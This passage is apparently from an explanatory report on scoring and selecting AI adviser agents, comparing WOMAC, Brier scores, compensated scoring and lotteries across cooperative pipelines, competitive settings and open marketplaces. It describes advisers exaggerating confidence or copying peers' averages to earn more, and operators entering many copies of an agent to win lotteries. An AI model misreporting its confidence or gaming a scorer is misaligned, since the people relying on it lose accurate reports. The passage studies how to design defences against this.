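In two past forecasting tournaments, with 1,683 and 304 participants, WOMAC scores predicted accuracy on new questions better than ordinary Brier scores did. WOMAC may therefore need fewer questions than an ordinary contest to find the best forecaster, while the lotteries need many more. Because the data came from past tournaments, they can't show how participants would have reported if they had known about WOMAC.

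Unlike the Brier score, WOMAC doesn't reward an adviser for knowing something that the best peers don't. Suppose an adviser correctly believes an event is 90% likely, while the best peers' average is 60%. Under WOMAC, an honest report gets a penalty of 0.09 and copying the peers' average gets none. Under the Brier score, honesty would have the lower expected penalty, 0.09 against 0.18. Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are unlikely to start guessing their peers' answers, because the method picks peers by their accuracy on real outcomes. That is less reassuring for advisers built on one language model, since even the most accurate of them may share a mistake. The smallest group in the tests had 100 forecasters, far more than most teams of agents have.

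### Matching the remedy to the setting

In a cooperative pipeline, where one team runs all the advisers, the separate scorer is the best starting point. The team can reward advisers for correct answers and honest confidence, leave the coordinator's choices out of the reward, and still use all the information in the record. If the coordinator is a language model, the team should also hide names from it and convey reliability through the scorer's corrected numbers. The team doesn't need payments or lotteries, which would add noise, because it can avoid creating the problem they solve. The team should repeat the four-arm test whenever it retrains the advisers, particularly on data that reflects which answers users accepted.

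Where advisers compete for work and the coordinator controls what they earn, compensated proper scoring is the first thing to try. It is simpler than APSM and did slightly better with real models. APSM becomes attractive when the coordinator's estimate of the benefit could be off by a few percent. If the coordinator can't estimate the benefit at all, it can choose advisers from past results alone, using a lottery or a standard weighting rule, though it will sometimes miss the adviser who knows the answer. Two easier measures may help in particular cases. The coordinator can check whether a failed question was answerable before it penalizes an adviser for admitting ignorance, and if it has some evidence of its own, it can favor the less expected of two equally credible answers.

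An open marketplace is the hardest setting, because nobody knows all the benefits and new identities are easy to create. Lotteries work badly there because an operator who enters nine copies of an agent against one rival holds about 90% of the tickets, however good the rival is. Copies could also pull a peer average towards themselves. The marketplace first has to make it expensive to abandon a name, perhaps by requiring a deposit worth more than an adviser could gain by exaggerating before buyers notice. Complaint-based penalties can then work without access to the true answers, though the merchants in Yang and colleagues' simulation improved substantially only when they received a note on what to change. Until such measures are in place, buyers should rely on results they can check rather than on an agent's stated confidence.
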